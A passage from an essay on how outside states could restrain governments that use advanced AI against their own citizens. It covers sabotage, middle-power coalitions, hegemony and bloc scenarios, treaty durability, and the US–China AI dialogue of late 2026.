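The sabotage proposal has a similar limit, because states would threaten sabotage in response to a rival's growing power, not its treatment of its people. A ruler who did not pursue superintelligence could kill his opponents without triggering an attack. But automation might give saboteurs new targets. If a central data centre directed police robots, disabling it could stop them whether or not the ruler gave in. This would not work against robots controlled by onboard computers, and the attack might also shut down hospitals and water supplies. Nobody has tried it, and attacking a nuclear power would still risk war.

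### What countries without frontier AI could offer

Most countries could not make such threats. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that countries without frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) could permanently lose economic and political influence. They might still grow richer, but the countries with the best AI could pull so far ahead that they no longer needed to listen to anyone else.

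Leicht points to events in 2026 as early signs. The American company Anthropic initially gave access to its Mythos model only to selected organisations, none of which were foreign companies or governments. An executive order later gave the US government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. During a dispute with Anthropic, the administration also used export controls that effectively cut off worldwide access to another of the company's models. These events show that a government can restrict access to AI. The claim that short delays would add up to permanent weakness is still a prediction.

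Countries might protect their own AI companies, but Leicht thinks this would raise costs throughout their economies and leave them with little that the leading AI countries wanted. He recommends hosting American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to AI, because the United States would lose computing power it had already paid for if it broke the deal. He also recommends strengthening industries that others cannot easily replace, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory and German or Japanese manufacturing.

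Following this advice might secure a country's access to AI but make it less willing to object to a massacre. A government whose hospitals and factories ran on a superpower's AI would have a lot to lose by criticising that superpower. Leicht himself says his strategy requires accepting deep technological dependence and some geopolitical submission.

Countries could also bargain together. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to cooperate because each would be weak negotiating alone with a dominant power. But an embargo on an essential part is less likely to hold when more countries make it. If only one country makes the part and there is an 80 per cent chance it would refuse to supply a murderous government, the embargo has an 80 per cent chance of holding. If four countries make it and each independently has the same chance of refusing, the chance that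 all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

Suppliers have cooperated before. The Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, and shortages of advanced chips have slowed China's AI development. But a superpower led that coalition for security reasons. There is no comparable case of smaller countries withholding technology from a superpower because it was killing its own people. Their leverage would also end once the superpower could make everything itself, and Leicht acknowledges that none of these positions is permanent.

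### One hegemon, two blocs or several powers

How much outsiders could do would also depend on how many states had advanced AI. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios for how AI might change the world order. Three simpler scenarios are enough to compare who could punish cruelty in each.

| World | Who could punish a cruel government? | Who would want to? | What rivalry does | Basis |
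|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hegemon | Nobody, if the hegemon is cruel; the hegemon, if another government is | Weaker states, perhaps; the hegemon if its leaders cared | There is none | Mostly argument |
| Two rival blocs | Each bloc, at the risk of war | The rival, when it served its interests | Shields clients; sometimes encourages restraint | Many Cold War cases |
| Several AI-equipped states | Several states, alone or together | Mainly neighbours that suffer from the violence | May restrain or shield | A few cases, mostly with weak targets |

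A hegemon with a lead like the one Sytsma models would have little to fear from abroad, so only people or institutions inside the country could restrain it. It could easily stop massacres elsewhere, because no rival would protect the killers, but it might choose not to. The United States had no equal in 1994, yet it did not send troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda.

If there were two rival blocs, each could hurt the other but neither could safely invade. During the Cold War, both superpowers overlooked killing by governments they wanted as allies. But the competition could also encourage restraint at home. In 1952 the US government told the Supreme Court, in the case that later ended legal segregation in schools, that racial discrimination was helping Soviet propaganda abroad. The United States was a democracy with a strong civil rights movement, so this is weak evidence about how an autocrat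 would behave.

If AI freed a bloc from needing foreign workers, markets or minerals, the bloc would have less reason to impress other countries, but also less reason to protect a brutal client. It might still protect the client to secure military bases or to stop it from aligning with the bloc's rival.

If there were several AI-equipped states, a smaller country's ruler would face more possible punishers but also have more possible protectors. Suppose each state has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to punish him and a 20 per cent chance of wanting to shield him, and one protector is enough to save him. With one outside state, he faces punishment 10 per cent of the time. The chance rises to 17 per cent with three states but falls to 8 per cent with ten, because at least one of the ten usually protects him.

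The European great powers did not always respond in the same way to massacres in the nineteenth-century Ottoman Empire. In 1860, after massacres of Christians in Lebanon and Damascus, they agreed to send a French force, though most of the killing had stopped before it arrived. When the sultan's troops and local mobs killed perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 Armenians in 1894–96, Britain sought stronger joint pressure, but Russia would not support using force. The Ottoman government was much weaker than those powers. A self-sufficient AI state would not need a protector, so the number of its rivals would matter only if some were willing to fight it.

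### Commitments made before dependence ends

Outsiders might do better to seek commitments while they still have something to withhold. In RAND's growth model, early restrictions were more effective than stronger ones imposed later. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections that use AI to check data centres without revealing their secrets, and off-switches controlled by more than one country. Governments could also divide control of an essential input, for example by making advanced chips that need regular authorisation from several countries.

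Most such proposals aim to limit a country's power. To protect its people, an agreement would also have to cover how the government used its AI. Inspectors might look for weapons aimed at civilians, and the other countries might refuse to renew chip authorisations after a massacre. No existing AI agreement between great powers covers how a government uses AI on its own people.

Signing an agreement would not be enough, because a ruler who later became self-sufficient could break it. Suppose breaking a promise would gain him 4, and other countries could initially impose a penalty of 10. If their power to punish him falls by 20 per cent a year, the penalty is worth 4.1 after four years and 3.3 after five, so from then on he gains by breaking the promise.

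Hong Kong offers some evidence of this. In 1984 China promised Britain that the territory would keep its freedoms and way of life for 50 years after 1997. Hong Kong's economy was almost a fifth the size of mainland China's in 1997, but less than 3 per cent of its size by 2020. That year China imposed a national security law, and the authorities later jailed many opposition politicians. Britain called the law a breach of the agreement. China said the law restored order after violent protests in 2019 and that Hong Kong was an internal matter. The protests may explain the law's timing better than the territory's declining importance, but Britain had little power to enforce the promise.

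Arms control treaties have lasted longer when both sides gained from them and could check compliance. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned missile. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. The Irregular Warfare Center says the arms control system that once encouraged mutual restraint has largely collapsed.

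Pimpale doubts that a country with a clear AI lead would accept limits that helped only its rivals. An agreement therefore seems more likely while neither side knows who will win, or while both fear an accident. A RAND newsletter compares the US–Chinese race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

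Suppose each side gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if racing carried a risk of disaster that lowered the racer's payoff by an average of 2, racing alone would bring 2 and racing together would leave each with −1. Holding back would then be the better choice for each. Fear of losing control of AI could therefore lead states to accept a treaty that they would not accept out of concern for another country's citizens.

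An agreement would last longer if it kept countries dependent on one another. For instance, each bloc could make a different essential part and promise not to copy the other's. Each would have to detect secret copying early enough to respond, and stockpiles would weaken the arrangement. Both would also have to accept higher costs and the risk that the other would cut them off over an unrelated quarrel.

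### The US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China had begun talking about AI by late 2026 but had not announced commitments of this kind. After President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it an AI dialogue. Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

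On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected both countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they would keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.
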